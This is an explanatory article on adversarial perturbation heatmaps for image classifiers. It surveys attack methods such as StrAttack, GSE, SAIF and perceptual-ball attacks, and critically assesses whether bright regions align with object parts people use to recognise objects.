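# Do adversarial perturbation heatmaps match human perception of objects?

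## What an adversarial perturbation heatmap shows

An image classifier is a computer model, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "minivan" or "badger". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, usually a small one, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers often draw the change as a heatmap, a coloured grid over the photograph that is bright where the pixel values changed a lot and dark where they changed little or not at all.

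Suppose an adversarial perturbation heatmap is bright over the wheel of a minivan. Someone who recognises minivans partly by their wheels will wonder whether the model used the wheel too. Answering that requires knowing what the attack computed and how much of it the heatmap shows.

### How an attack computes the change

The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. A final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Because the model is differentiable, software can calculate how fast a logit would change if a single pixel value rose slightly. These rates of change, one for each pixel value, make up the input gradient. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its input gradient contains 268,203 numbers.

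An attacker with access to the model's parameters can read this gradient and follow it. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand, say "computer" for a photograph of a badger. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, trace the usual formulation to work from 2013, and Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, still start from nearly the same one. With x for the picture, δ for the change and t for the wrong label, the problem is:

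minimise L(x + δ, t) + c · D(δ), choosing δ so that x + δ is still a valid picture

L is a loss, a number that is large while the model is far from answering t. D is the size of the change, and the constant c sets how much size counts against success. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the gap between the highest other logit and the logit of t as its loss, which stops falling once t leads by a set margin. After that, only the size penalty affects the optimisation, so it removes whatever change isn't needed to keep the wrong label. The computer takes a small step against the gradient, clips the result to the allowed range of pixel values, and repeats this hundreds of times. Heshmati and colleagues use the same method for an untargeted attack by setting t, at every step, to the wrong label that is most probable at that point.

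The size of a perturbation also needs a definition, and the field uses several. The l0 norm counts the pixel values that changed. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change. A perturbation can be smaller than another under one norm and larger under a different one. In the average-case ImageNet trials of Xu and colleagues, the widely used C&W attack changed 263,140 pixel values, with an l2 norm of 0.679. Their group-sparse attack, which concentrates its changes in a few patches, changed 52,328 values but had a larger l2 norm of 1.06.

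### From the perturbation to the heatmap

To draw the heatmap, one cuts the perturbation into patches, computes the size of the change within each patch, and turns that number into a colour. Take a grey picture of 4 by 4 pixels and this perturbation, cut into four patches of 2 by 2:

```
 3  -4  |  0   1
 0   0  |  0   0
--------+--------
 0   0  |  1   1
 0   0  |  1   1
```

The top-left patch holds the values (3, -4, 0, 0), and its l2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The top-right patch, (0, 1, 0, 0), has norm 1. The bottom-left patch is all zeros and has norm 0, and the bottom-right patch, (1, 1, 1, 1), has norm 2. So the heatmap consists of four numbers:

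```
5  1
0  2
```

The squared changes add up to 30, and 25 of that comes from the top-left patch, so the heatmap shows one bright corner.

Xu and colleagues build their opening example this way, with patches of 13 by 13 pixels and all three colour channels, so each coloured cell represents 507 numbers. A photograph 299 pixels wide becomes 529 cells. In another figure, they colour the cells by the average absolute change instead of the l2 norm, which can change the order of the patches by brightness. A patch of (2, 2, 2, 2) has an l2 norm of 4, so it would look dimmer than the top-left patch above, which has a norm of 5. But its average absolute change is 2, compared with 1.75 for the top-left patch, so by that measure it would look brighter.

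Whichever measure is used, the heatmap doesn't show the sign or pattern of the change within a patch. The patches (3, -4, 0, 0), (-3, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) all have norm 5 and get the same colour, though they look different and could have quite different effects on the model. Reversing every sign in a perturbation also leaves the heatmap unchanged, but if the change is small enough for the model to respond roughly linearly, the reversed perturbation would raise the true class's score about as much as the original lowered it.

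For the same model and picture, the heatmap also depends on which norm the attacker chose to penalise or cap. For example, raising each of three pixels might increase the wrong logit relative to the true one, with slopes 4, 3 and 1. If the attacker caps the l-infinity norm, the best attack raises all three pixels by the full allowance, and the heatmap is flat. If the attacker caps the l2 norm, the best changes are in the proportion 4 : 3 : 1. If the attacker may change only one pixel, the whole change goes to the pixel with slope 4. The flat case occurs in practice with the fast gradient method, which Dao and Lee describe. This method moves each pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope, so its heatmap can be almost uniformly bright even when the slopes differ greatly in size.

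### Saliency maps and deletion masks

Two other kinds of picture look much like perturbation heatmaps, and people easily take one for another.

A saliency map, in its simplest form, colours each pixel by the size of its slope in the input gradient, without changing the photograph. Large slopes mark pixels to which the output is sensitive, but these are not necessarily the pixels the model used. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds everything up. Its gradient is w for every picture, so a robin and a blank wall get identical saliency maps, which cannot indicate what was important in either. They consider the problem smaller but still present for neural networks, and think it may explain why gradient maps often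 respond strongly in places with no obvious information.

For a linear classifier that decides between two classes, the smallest change in l2 norm that flips the answer is a multiple of w, so the perturbation heatmap has the same shape as the saliency map, and that shape is the same for every picture. If it happened to be bright where the minivan's wheel is, it would be equally bright there for a photograph of an empty road. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) recounts a related argument that adversarial perturbations exist because images have so many pixels that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the response, as also happens in linear classifiers. This argument gives no particular reason to expect the perturbation to fall on the object.

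In a neural network, the saliency map and the perturbation heatmap differ. The gradient describes the effect of infinitely small changes to the original photograph, one pixel at a time. An attack takes many steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and changes many pixels together, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on how the others have already changed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, criticise an older kind of saliency map, designed for attacks, because it ignores this dependence between pixels.

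Fong and Vedaldi compute a deletion mask by searching for the smallest region whose removal makes the model lose confidence in a class. They minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)), where x is the image and m is a mask with values between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The model's score for class c is f_c, Φ removes the masked region, and λ sets how heavily removal is penalised. Removing the region means blurring it, painting it a constant colour or filling it with noise. They also describe the reverse search, for the smallest region that must be kept to maintain the score.

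On paper this closely resembles the attack problem, because both lower a score while penalising the size of the change. They differ in the changes they permit. An adversarial perturbation may put any values into the pixels, including values that add something new. A mask is only supposed to take things away, but Fong and Vedaldi found that masks free to take any shape can also add structure. One of their masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another introduced sharp artefacts into the sky beside a pole instead of deleting the pole. They curbed this by shifting the mask at random during the optimisation, penalising ragged masks, and computing the mask at a coarse resolution before enlarging it. These measures suppress much the same freedom that an adversarial attack exploits. In return, the masks are easy to check. A rival saliency method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck,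 but when they perturbed a box around the bumper, the model's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Two readings of a bright region

The model picks the class with the highest logit, so a perturbation can change the label by lowering the logit of the true class, raising the logit of another class, or both. Over the minivan's wheel, the perturbation may have weakened the evidence for "minivan", which would give some reason to think the model had relied on the wheel. But it may instead have added evidence for the wrong class there because the wheel's round, dark shape was easy to turn into a feature of that class. In that case, we can learn very little from the heatmap about how the model recognised the minivan before the attack.

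The opening example in *Structured Adversarial Attack* is additive in this way, at least in the paper's interpretation. The paper describes an attack that made the model label a photograph of an ostrich "unicycle", and reports that the bright region takes its shape from the wrong class, matching the frame of the unicycle.

Xu and colleagues (2019) devised a way to tell the cases apart. They start from the successful adversarial picture, undo the change in one patch of 13 by 13 pixels, and measure how far the true class's logit recovers, d₀, and how far the target's logit drops, dₜ. Then they compute r = log₂(dₜ/d₀). If r is above 1, the patch did more than twice as much to promote the target as to suppress the true class, and they call it promotion-dominated. If r is below -1, they call it suppression-dominated, and anything in between counts as balanced. For example, if undoing a patch raised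 the true class's logit by 0.5 and lowered the target's by 2, r would be 2, and the patch would be promotion-dominated.

In the badger example, which the attack turned into a "computer", most patches mainly promoted the target. Across 5,000 adversarial examples from four attack methods and two networks, the l2 norm of a patch's change correlated with its total effect, d₀ + dₜ. The correlation was weaker for the iterated fast gradient method, as expected for an attack that changes every pixel. For attacks that penalize the size of the perturbation, brightness is therefore a fair guide to how much a patch contributed, but not to the direction of its effect. The measurement of these effects is also limited because it removes one patch while the others stay in place. It also replaces negative effects with a tiny positive constant, so a patch that worked against the attack looks unimportant.

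They also tried to confine an attack to the region most important to the true class. They located this region with class activation mapping, which uses the network's late layers to find the parts of an image that matter for a class. When the attack was meant to turn a flatworm into a "knot", confining it raised the largest change in any patch from 0.25 to 1.2. They attribute this to the original perturbation having boosted "knot" elsewhere in the picture. This is evidence against the idea that bright regions simply mark the parts the model used to recognize the object.

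A heatmap from an untargeted attack may well show more suppression of the true class's features than one from a targeted attack, but we can't assume that it shows only suppression. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) write in *SAIF* that an untargeted attack only diminishes features of the true class, whereas a targeted attack introduces features of the target. This seems too simple, because their example loss, cross-entropy, depends on all the logits. An untargeted attacker who maximises it for the true class also gains by raising the logit of any strong rival. The untargeted attack of Heshmati and colleagues explicitly aims at the most probable rival.

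Both effects can happen in the same spot. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that made a network classify a plane as a car. In the unaltered pictures, one neuron responded to the wheels of planes and another to the wheels of cars. After the attack, the plane-wheel neuron picked out almost nothing, while the car-wheel neuron responded to the plane's wheel. The network was still using the wheel, but now as evidence for "car". A heatmap that highlighted the wheel would show the correct location but not this change in what the wheel was evidence for. This is a case study of particular neurons, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

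### Three senses of "interpretable"

Authors who call adversarial perturbations interpretable do not all mean the same thing. *Structured Adversarial Attack* takes better interpretability to mean better correspondence with discriminative image regions, which it finds by running tools on the model itself. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is about what the pattern looks like, and hypothesises that perturbations contain features people can recognise, such as the tyre of a car or a cock's crest. Lin et al., in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, distinguish "obscuring noise" from "leading noise" and hope that this will help to interpret how perturbations mislead a classifier. Dao and Lee define interpretation as explaining what a network has learned in terms a person can understand, and by that standard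 they list the difficulty of grasping what the added noise means as a disadvantage of adversarial examples.

Three claims need separate names.

- **Location alignment** is agreement between where a perturbation is strong and which regions people rely on to recognise the object. To test it, one has to find out from people which regions those are, and compare.
- **Content alignment** means that the pattern of the perturbation resembles something people recognise. The test is to show people the pattern itself. A heatmap cannot serve, since it has thrown the pattern away.
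- **Usefulness to a person** means that someone who sees the perturbation, or its heatmap, understands the model better than someone who does not, for instance by predicting its mistakes more accurately.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A patch of meaningless static can sit exactly on the wheel, and a faint tyre can appear in the sky. Heshmati and colleagues report something close to the static case. On models with ordinary training, their perturbations lay partly on the object, yet they judged that these reflected how the model perceives the image and were not meaningful to the human eye. (Models that have trained on adversarial examples may behave differently.)

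Usefulness is the loosest of the three. Elliott points out that if an explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, adversarial perturbations are already explanations. That alone does not make them helpful to a reader. Good alignment can even mislead. Someone who saw the plane's wheel highlighted might conclude that the attack had stopped the network from using the wheel, when the network was still using it. A heatmap can also be informative when it aligns poorly with human perception. If the heatmap for a minivan were bright over a dealer's watermark in the corner of the photograph, it would match nothing people use to recognise a minivan, but it would give the classifier's developer an excellent reason to look at the training data.

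## The case that perturbations fall on meaningful object parts

Several research groups report that, with the right kind of attack, the bright regions of a perturbation heatmap fall on the object, and often on a part that people would name. The minivan with a bright wheel would be one example. Another would be a photograph of a lacewing, a small insect with large transparent wings, where the heatmap is bright over the wings and dark over the leaf behind them.

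The argument depends on penalising the attack for each extra region it changes. The C&W attack penalises only the l2 norm and changes almost every patch of the picture, so its heatmap is a poor guide to location. With a penalty on each region, the attack alters only those that do the most to change the label relative to the penalty. Xu and colleagues describe these as "minimally sufficient regions that make attacks successful". If these regions turn out to be the wings of a lacewing, then the network's answer is easiest to change where people look to recognise the insect, which would suggest that the network relies on something similar.

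In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023) state the conclusion most boldly. They write that traditional perturbations look like noise to people but act as features for the network, while their own approach "bridges the gap between human perception and machine interpretation".

This claim goes further than the argument supports. The part of an image where the smallest change alters the label may not be the part people use to recognise the object, and only data from people can show whether the two match. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from comparing the perturbations with boxes drawn around the object or with maps computed from the network, and from the researchers' own impressions of the pictures.

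### Charging for each patch

In StrAttack, their group-sparse attack, Xu and colleagues slide a square mask, r pixels wide, over the picture in steps of S pixels. Each position of the mask defines a group of pixel values, and the groups overlap if S is smaller than r. In the trials on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, S equals r, so the groups tile the picture.

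They then add this penalty to the attack problem:

g(δ) = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δₙ‖₂

Here δᵢ is the part of the perturbation that lies in patch i. Because the penalty adds up the norms without squaring them, it is smallest, for the same overall l2 norm, when the whole change is in one patch. For example, four patches with a norm of 1 each have a combined l2 norm of 2, the same as a single patch with a norm of 2, but the penalty is 4 for the four patches and 2 for the single patch. Within a patch, the penalty depends only on the norm, so (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a penalty of 2.

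The problem is to minimise f(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τg(δ), where f is the loss for the target label t, and γ and τ weight the two penalties. In addition, x + δ must be a valid image, and no pixel value may change by more than ε.

This is awkward to solve in one go because the penalty g has a kink wherever a patch is exactly zero, which is where most patches should end up. Xu and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which makes a separate copy of the perturbation for each part of the problem: the overall size, the patch penalty, the limits on pixel values and the network's loss. The computer updates each copy using only that copy's part of the problem, while an extra term pulls the copies towards each other until they match. Only the update for the loss needs the network's gradient, since the others have exact formulas.

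The update for the patch penalty produces sparsity by subtracting a fixed amount, τ/ρ, from the norm of every patch and setting any patch with a smaller norm to zero. The constant ρ controls how strongly the method pulls the copies together. If τ/ρ is 1.5, four patches with norms 5, 1, 0 and 2, like those in the earlier worked heatmap, end up with norms 3.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Over many rounds, a patch stays in the perturbation only if the loss keeps increasing its norm enough to offset the subtraction.

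Most adversarial examples from the C&W attack depend on their many small changes. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest C&W changes, as many as StrAttack makes, just 6.7% of the examples still worked. A group-sparse attack like StrAttack therefore finds a different solution from a dense attack like C&W, rather than the same one with the small changes removed.

### What the StrAttack pictures show

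Xu and colleagues offer several pictures as evidence of where perturbations fall, including two that fit the claim well. In one, StrAttack made the network label a goose "sorrel" (a kind of horse) by changing a few regions on the goose's head, a perturbation they call "more consistent with human perception". In the other, the attack made the network label a stove "water ouzel" (a bird). They compared that perturbation with a class activation map and concluded that a few changes were enough to suppress the stove's features.

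The ostrich that the network came to label "unicycle" fits this case less well, because Xu and colleagues see a unicycle frame in the bright region, which is not a part of an ostrich. Someone marking the parts by which they recognise an ostrich would presumably mark the neck, legs or plumage. The bright region could still overlap with some of these, if the legs form the lines of the frame, but its resemblance to a unicycle isn't evidence that it does. The resemblance must also be rough, because the heatmap has only 23 by 23 cells. A viewer who knows the target label will also find a frame in it more easily than one who doesn't.

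Xu and colleagues also attacked photographs that contain both the true object and the target object. In one, they made the network output "street sign" instead of the correct label, "pug". They found that the perturbation suppressed the region most important for "pug" and promoted the one important for "street sign". Both regions are meaningful, and a person could name either. A heatmap of this attack could therefore be bright on a sign that has nothing to do with recognising the dog, and still support the claim that perturbations fall on objects.

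A digit example raises a similar problem. StrAttack turned a handwritten 4 into a "3" by making the strongest changes to pixels that belong to the shape of a 3. This makes sense to a human viewer as an edit, since it is how someone would turn a 4 into a 3 with a pen and an eraser. But those pixels aren't necessarily the ones people use to recognise the 4.

### Spreading out from the first changed pixels

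GSE, an attack by Sadiku and colleagues, first selects the pixels to change and then determines how much to change them. It doesn't use a fixed grid of patches.

In the first phase, the attack penalises the square roots of the sizes of the individual changes. The penalty is λ(√|w₁| + √|w₂| + …), where w is the perturbation. One change of 4 adds 2λ to the penalty, while four changes of 1 add 4λ, so the penalty favours a few large changes over many small ones. By itself, this produces a very sparse but easily visible perturbation, which may not affect the most important pixels.

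So GSE gives every pixel its own λ and adjusts it at each step. It marks the pixels changed so far and blurs the marks so that they spread to neighbouring pixels. Where the blurred value M is above zero, the attack divides the pixel's λ by 1 + M. Everywhere else it divides λ by a constant q, which is at most 1. This lowers the penalty for changing pixels next to an existing change and, if q is below 1, raises it for distant pixels.

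These adjustments compound quickly. Suppose q is 0.5 and M is 0.5 at a pixel beside an existing change. One adjustment lowers that pixel's λ from 1 to 0.67 and raises a distant pixel's λ from 1 to 2. If M stayed the same for five rounds, the distant pixel's λ would be 243 times as large as the nearby pixel's.

In the second phase, the method can change only pixels whose λ ended below its starting value. It minimises L(x + w, t) + μ‖w‖₂ over these pixels, where L is the loss and μ sets the weight of the perturbation's size. This makes the perturbation fainter without letting it spread to other pixels.

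Sadiku and colleagues tried untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, as the model under attack. They compared GSE with StrAttack and with FWnucl, an attack that uses another kind of group norm:

| Attack | Success rate | Pixels changed, on average | Separate clusters, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.42 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 |
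| FWnucl | 47.4% | 13,760 | 3.79 |

The averages include only successful attacks, so the figures for FWnucl cover only the photographs on which it worked, which were fewer than half. The paper reports that GSE changed 0.5% of the pixels, which seems to be a mistake. In another trial, it reports 12,014 changed pixels as 13.4% of the image, which implies images of about 299 by 299 pixels. At that size, GSE's 1,629 changed pixels would be 1.8% of the image.

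That other trial used targeted attacks, and GSE's advantage there was much smaller. GSE changed 12,014 pixels on average, compared with 15,071 for StrAttack. Getting a particular wrong label is much harder than getting any wrong label, so the heatmap covers more of the picture.

These sparsity results are impressive, but a pixel count doesn't show where the pixels are. To assess location, Sadiku and colleagues use a score that compares the perturbation with the pixels the network is sensitive to, and they show perturbations beside class activation maps. They judge that the perturbations cover the most discriminative areas of the objects. Both comparisons are based on the network, and neither uses human judgements of which parts of the object matter.

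### Does the penalty create the clusters?

The clusters in these heatmaps may seem unremarkable, since the researchers built clustering into the attacks. StrAttack penalizes a change less if it is confined to one patch than if it is spread over several. GSE goes further and reduces the penalty for changing pixels next to those already changed. Any attack of this kind will tend to produce a few compact blobs, whether or not the network recognizes objects the way people do.

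This is right about the clustering, but the penalty does not choose which region changes. If two patches in StrAttack swap their contents, the penalty stays exactly the same. A cluster on the goose's head costs as much as an identical cluster on the grass, so the preference for the head has to come from somewhere else. It comes almost entirely from the loss, which depends on the network and the photograph. (The limits on pixel values also matter a little, because a pixel that is already white can only become darker.)

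A successful attack doesn't have to touch the object either. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) describes LaVAN, an attack that can make a network mistake a daisy for a jaguar by changing only 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture. This makes it more informative when an attack that uses a smaller perturbation falls on the object. However, LaVAN differs from such attacks because it adds a patch of noise that, as Xu and colleagues point out, people can see. It shows that changing a corner of the picture can be enough to change the label, but not that this takes as small a perturbation as changing the object.

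The reply works less well for GSE. At first, the loss alone determines which pixels change, and the attack picks those with the steepest slopes. After that, the falling penalty for changing their neighbours can keep the attack in the same area, even if another region would have worked as well or better. A slight advantage at the first step could produce a bright cluster on a lacewing's wing, and the heatmap would look the same if the advantage had been large.

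How researchers define the groups also matters. Square patches don't depend on what the photograph shows. But Sadiku and colleagues also compare GSE with a version of another attack, Homotopy-Attack, whose groups are superpixels, small regions that an algorithm forms from similar neighbouring pixels. Superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, so a perturbation may have the outline of a wheel partly because the groups already followed that outline. The loss still determines whether the perturbation falls on the wheel or the road, so the reply still holds for location, but not for shape.

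Clusters can also land on the object by luck. If the object fills 40% of the photograph and eight clusters fall at random, about as many as GSE produces on average, the chance that at least one lands on the object is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. Someone looking for a bright spot on a nameable part in such heatmaps will nearly always find one. To rule out luck, one could move each cluster to other places in the same photograph, let the attack optimise the changes again there, and compare how large they have to be. If the wing needed a much smaller change than equally large areas of leaf, the bright region would be informative about the network.

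Even that result would only show where the label is easiest to change. As the flatworm example showed, the region that matters most for the correct label may not be one where a small perturbation produces the wrong label.

### A sparse attack without groups

An attack that doesn't reward clustering would avoid much of this objection. SAIF, an attack by Imtiaz and colleagues, limits the number of changed pixel values but doesn't group pixels or favour neighbouring ones. The altered picture is x + s ⊙ p, where x is the original picture and ⊙ multiplies two grids of numbers entry by entry. The perturbation p holds the changes, none larger than ε. The mask s holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value, which sets how much of that change takes effect. The entries of s add up to at most k.

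The computer adjusts both parts together. At each step it finds the k pixel values where opening the mask would help the attack most, forms a mask with ones at those positions and zeros elsewhere, and moves s partway towards that mask. The untargeted attack succeeded on 89.02% of the ImageNet photographs for Inception-v3, another convolutional network, when it changed 1,000 pixel values (0.37% of the total) by at most 10 each on a scale of 0 to 255.

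Imtiaz and colleagues observe that SAIF mostly changes semantically meaningful pixels. To measure this, they use the bounding boxes that come with ImageNet, which mark the extent of the labelled object. They prefer these to class activation maps because such maps sometimes fail. This is a real improvement, since the standard of comparison no longer comes from the network. With A for the changed pixels and S for the pixels in the box, their localisation score is:

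Loc = |A ∩ S| / (|S| + |A outside S|)

On ResNet50, SAIF scored 0.126 for untargeted attacks and 0.118 for targeted ones. Three other sparse attacks, SparseFool, GreedyFool and TSAA, scored between 0.001 and 0.006. At first sight, only SAIF's perturbations fall on the object.

But the score depends heavily on how many pixels an attack changes. Suppose the box covers a third of a 299-by-299-pixel picture, or about 29,800 pixels. If the attack changes 200 pixels, all inside the box, the score is 200/29,800, or 0.0067, although the location is perfect. If the 200 pixels were scattered at random over the whole picture, the score would be about 0.0022. So a score of 0.006 may be close to the best possible for an attack this sparse.

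SAIF's own score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The paper gives k as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. With 200 changed pixels, a score of 0.126 requires a box that covers less than 2% of the picture. With 2,000, the box may cover up to about 18%. A few photographs of tiny objects could pull the average up, but objects in ImageNet photographs usually fill much more than 2% of the picture. The comparison seems to mix up sparsity and location, and it can't show that SAIF's changes fall on the object more reliably than its rivals' do. The paper's pictures suggest that the rivals' changes fall there too, since Imtiaz and colleagues criticise them for leaving conspicuous marks around the face of a leopard and on the outlines of a forklift and an albatross.

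Their observation about target classes is more informative. They attacked the same photographs twice, with a different wrong label as the target each time. The changes to an animate subject were mainly on the face when the target was another animate class, and typically on the body when it was an inanimate object. This is an impression from a few examples, but it is a problem for location alignment. People recognise the animal by the same regions in both cases, because the original photograph and its true label are the same. If the bright region moves from the face to the body, at most one of the two heatmaps can match those regions closely.

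### Limiting the change inside the network

Elliott starts from perturbations that miss the object. According to Elliott, the smallest edit that stops a network from answering "bird" in practice makes non-local changes that break the classifier, rather than altering the bird. The paper links this to exploding gradients, where a small change to the picture can grow from layer to layer until it has an enormous effect on the final scores. An attacker who only has to keep the pixel changes small can exploit this growth anywhere in the picture, and so has little reason to alter the bird itself.

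Elliott's remedy is to penalise changes in the network's intermediate layers as well. With x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one, the attack minimises:

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂²

M is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest other score. The target T is negative (the localisation tests use −2), so the first term pushes the margin below zero, which changes the label. Cₗ is the output of layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. This sum is called the perceptual loss, although it measures differences in the network's responses and involves no human observers. The perturbed picture has to stay within a "perceptual ball", a region around the original picture in which these responses don't change much.

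No part of this formula rewards neighbouring pixels for changing together. Still, Elliott found that the perturbation became more compact and better centred on the object as the penalty covered more and higher layers. In one example, it highlighted a butterfly among flowers. This is some evidence that group penalties aren't the only reason perturbations gather on objects. The evidence is imperfect because a unit in an intermediate layer already responds to a whole neighbourhood of pixels, and Elliott blurs the perturbation before using it as a saliency map.

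The localisation test used the first 2,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. For each photograph, the researchers kept the brightest parts of the map, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with the box around the object. If the area shared by the two boxes was at least half of the area they covered together, the map had found the object. They tried many brightness thresholds for every method. At each method's best threshold, the results were as follows:

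| Method | Share of photographs in which it missed the object |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, a common type of class activation map | 0.48 |
| Adversarial perturbation without the perceptual loss | 0.46 |
| Best of the rival methods | 0.44 |
| Perturbation with the perceptual loss | 0.43 |
| The same, multiplied by the input gradient | 0.41 |

The perceptual loss helps, but less than the pictures suggest. For one set of pictures, Elliott chose photographs in which the perturbation without the perceptual loss did not align with the object. Over all 2,000 photographs, the perturbation without this loss did slightly better than Grad-CAM. Adding the loss lowered the error by three percentage points, or about 60 photographs, and the researchers had used the first 1,000 of the same photographs to decide which layers to include. The comparison also lacks a baseline that draws a box in the middle of every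 picture, which could do well because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject near the centre.

A good result on this test also doesn't show that a map has found a meaningful part, because the test rewards maps that cover the full extent of the object. If a map highlighted only the wheel of a minivan, its box would be far too small and it would count as a miss. A map that covered the whole van evenly would pass without singling out the wheels.

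In Elliott's examples, the perturbations tended to highlight the textured interior of an object, such as a pair of socks, whereas some other methods highlighted the edges. The paper links this to the known tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to rely on texture. If that is the reason, a perturbation can fall on the right object because the network recognises it in a way that people may not. Some maps also wrongly marked things next to the object, such as the human legs behind a lawnmower.

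*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) makes a similar case for two attacks, PGAP and FPGAP. It uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two images, to map where each attack distorts the picture. It then compares these maps with heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, another method for finding the regions that influence a network's prediction. In the paper's examples, the maps and heatmaps agree very well, and very few distortions fall outside the highlighted regions. On handwritten digits, PGAP put its changes in and around the digit, while other attacks spread theirs across the image.

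The digit result is easier to interpret because the background is empty and anyone can see where the digit is. For natural photographs, agreement with Grad-CAM++ means that the attack changes regions that are important to the network's output, but people may not consider the same regions important. The paper presents these comparisons as illustrative examples, so we can't infer from them how often the agreement holds.

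### The wheel as a weak point

The best evidence that an attack can act on a nameable part comes from the plane that a network mistook for a car. *Structured Adversarial Attack* and *GSE* infer a part's importance from where the perturbation falls, but *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* examines what individual neurons respond to. The attack nearly silenced the plane-wheel neuron in that photograph and six others. The paper's maps of vulnerable regions also marked the wheels.

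This example is hand-picked, but it is hard to dismiss the wheel as a shape someone happened to see in a heatmap.

The paper concludes that the wheel is a non-robust feature for telling planes from cars, meaning a pattern that helps predict the label but that a small change can make misleading. This explanation for why a perturbation falls on a wheel differs from the one human perception suggests. Both planes and cars have wheels, so a person telling them apart would do better to look for wings.

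## The case that perturbations contain features people recognise

An adversarial perturbation, viewed directly instead of as a heatmap, usually looks like coloured static. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the static contains features people can recognise. People label photographs by features they can see, so a network that gets the labels right must respond to at least some of these features. To change the label, an attack has to interfere with whatever the network responds to, so the perturbation should contain recognisable features too. If nobody can see them, something must be covering them up.

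This argument has a gap. If a network responds both to the outline of a shark and to a texture too faint for people to notice, the attack can change the label by altering only the texture. The claim therefore needs evidence from the perturbations themselves. Menn and colleagues looked for that evidence by removing the static.

### Averaging over 270 networks

The features may be hard to see for two reasons. A network's gradient varies erratically from pixel to pixel, which makes the perturbation noisy. Each network also learns only some of the useful features, so one network's perturbation might contain part of a shark's fin and another's part of its tail.

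Both problems should shrink if one attacks the same photograph on many networks and averages the perturbations. The fullest account of this method is in the 2023 sequel, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. The formula is:

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here x is the photograph, Vᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds for network i, and Nᵢⱼ is small random noise drawn separately for each copy of the photograph. The researchers used 270 networks (m) and 10 noisy copies for each network (n), so each averaged perturbation combines 2,700 perturbations. They did this for 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. The main attacks were C&W, BIM (the iterative fast gradient method) and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

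Averaging works because it shrinks the part of the perturbation that is specific to each network while preserving the part they share. Suppose every network's perturbation is the sum of a shared pattern of typical size 1 and a network-specific pattern of typical size 10, and the specific patterns are independent. In a single perturbation, the shared pattern accounts for about 1% of the squared l2 norm, so nobody will see it. Averaging over 270 networks leaves the shared pattern at 1 but divides the specific part by √270, or about 16, which reduces it to 0.6. The shared pattern then accounts for about 73% of the squared norm.

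The noisy copies help less than the same number of extra networks would, because ten perturbations from one network share that network's peculiarities. When the researchers averaged only over networks, without adding noise, the shapes were fainter but still visible, so the noise can't be producing them.

The researchers also didn't clip the perturbed images to valid pixel values, as is usual, because clipping could accidentally add the photograph's shapes to the perturbation. With clipping, a white pixel can only become darker. The researchers reverse the signs of an untargeted perturbation to display it, so a darkened white pixel would appear bright, as it does in the photograph. In a test with a lemon, clipping did make the perturbation look more like the fruit.

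### Masking and generation

For a photograph of a shark, the perturbation from a single network looks like noise, while the averaged perturbation shows the shark's outline and resembles a faint photographic negative. It contains features of the true object with the opposite sign, so adding it to the photograph partly cancels those features. The researchers call this the masking effect.

If a fin is 20 brightness levels darker than the water, for example, a perturbation that lightens the fin by one level and darkens the water by one reduces the contrast to 18. In a linear classifier, subtracting a tenth of the shark pattern would also subtract a tenth of its contribution to the "shark" score. But most networks would still label the photograph "shark" if the shark faded by a tenth. If masking is what changes the label, it must selectively cancel the details that most affect the networks' output.

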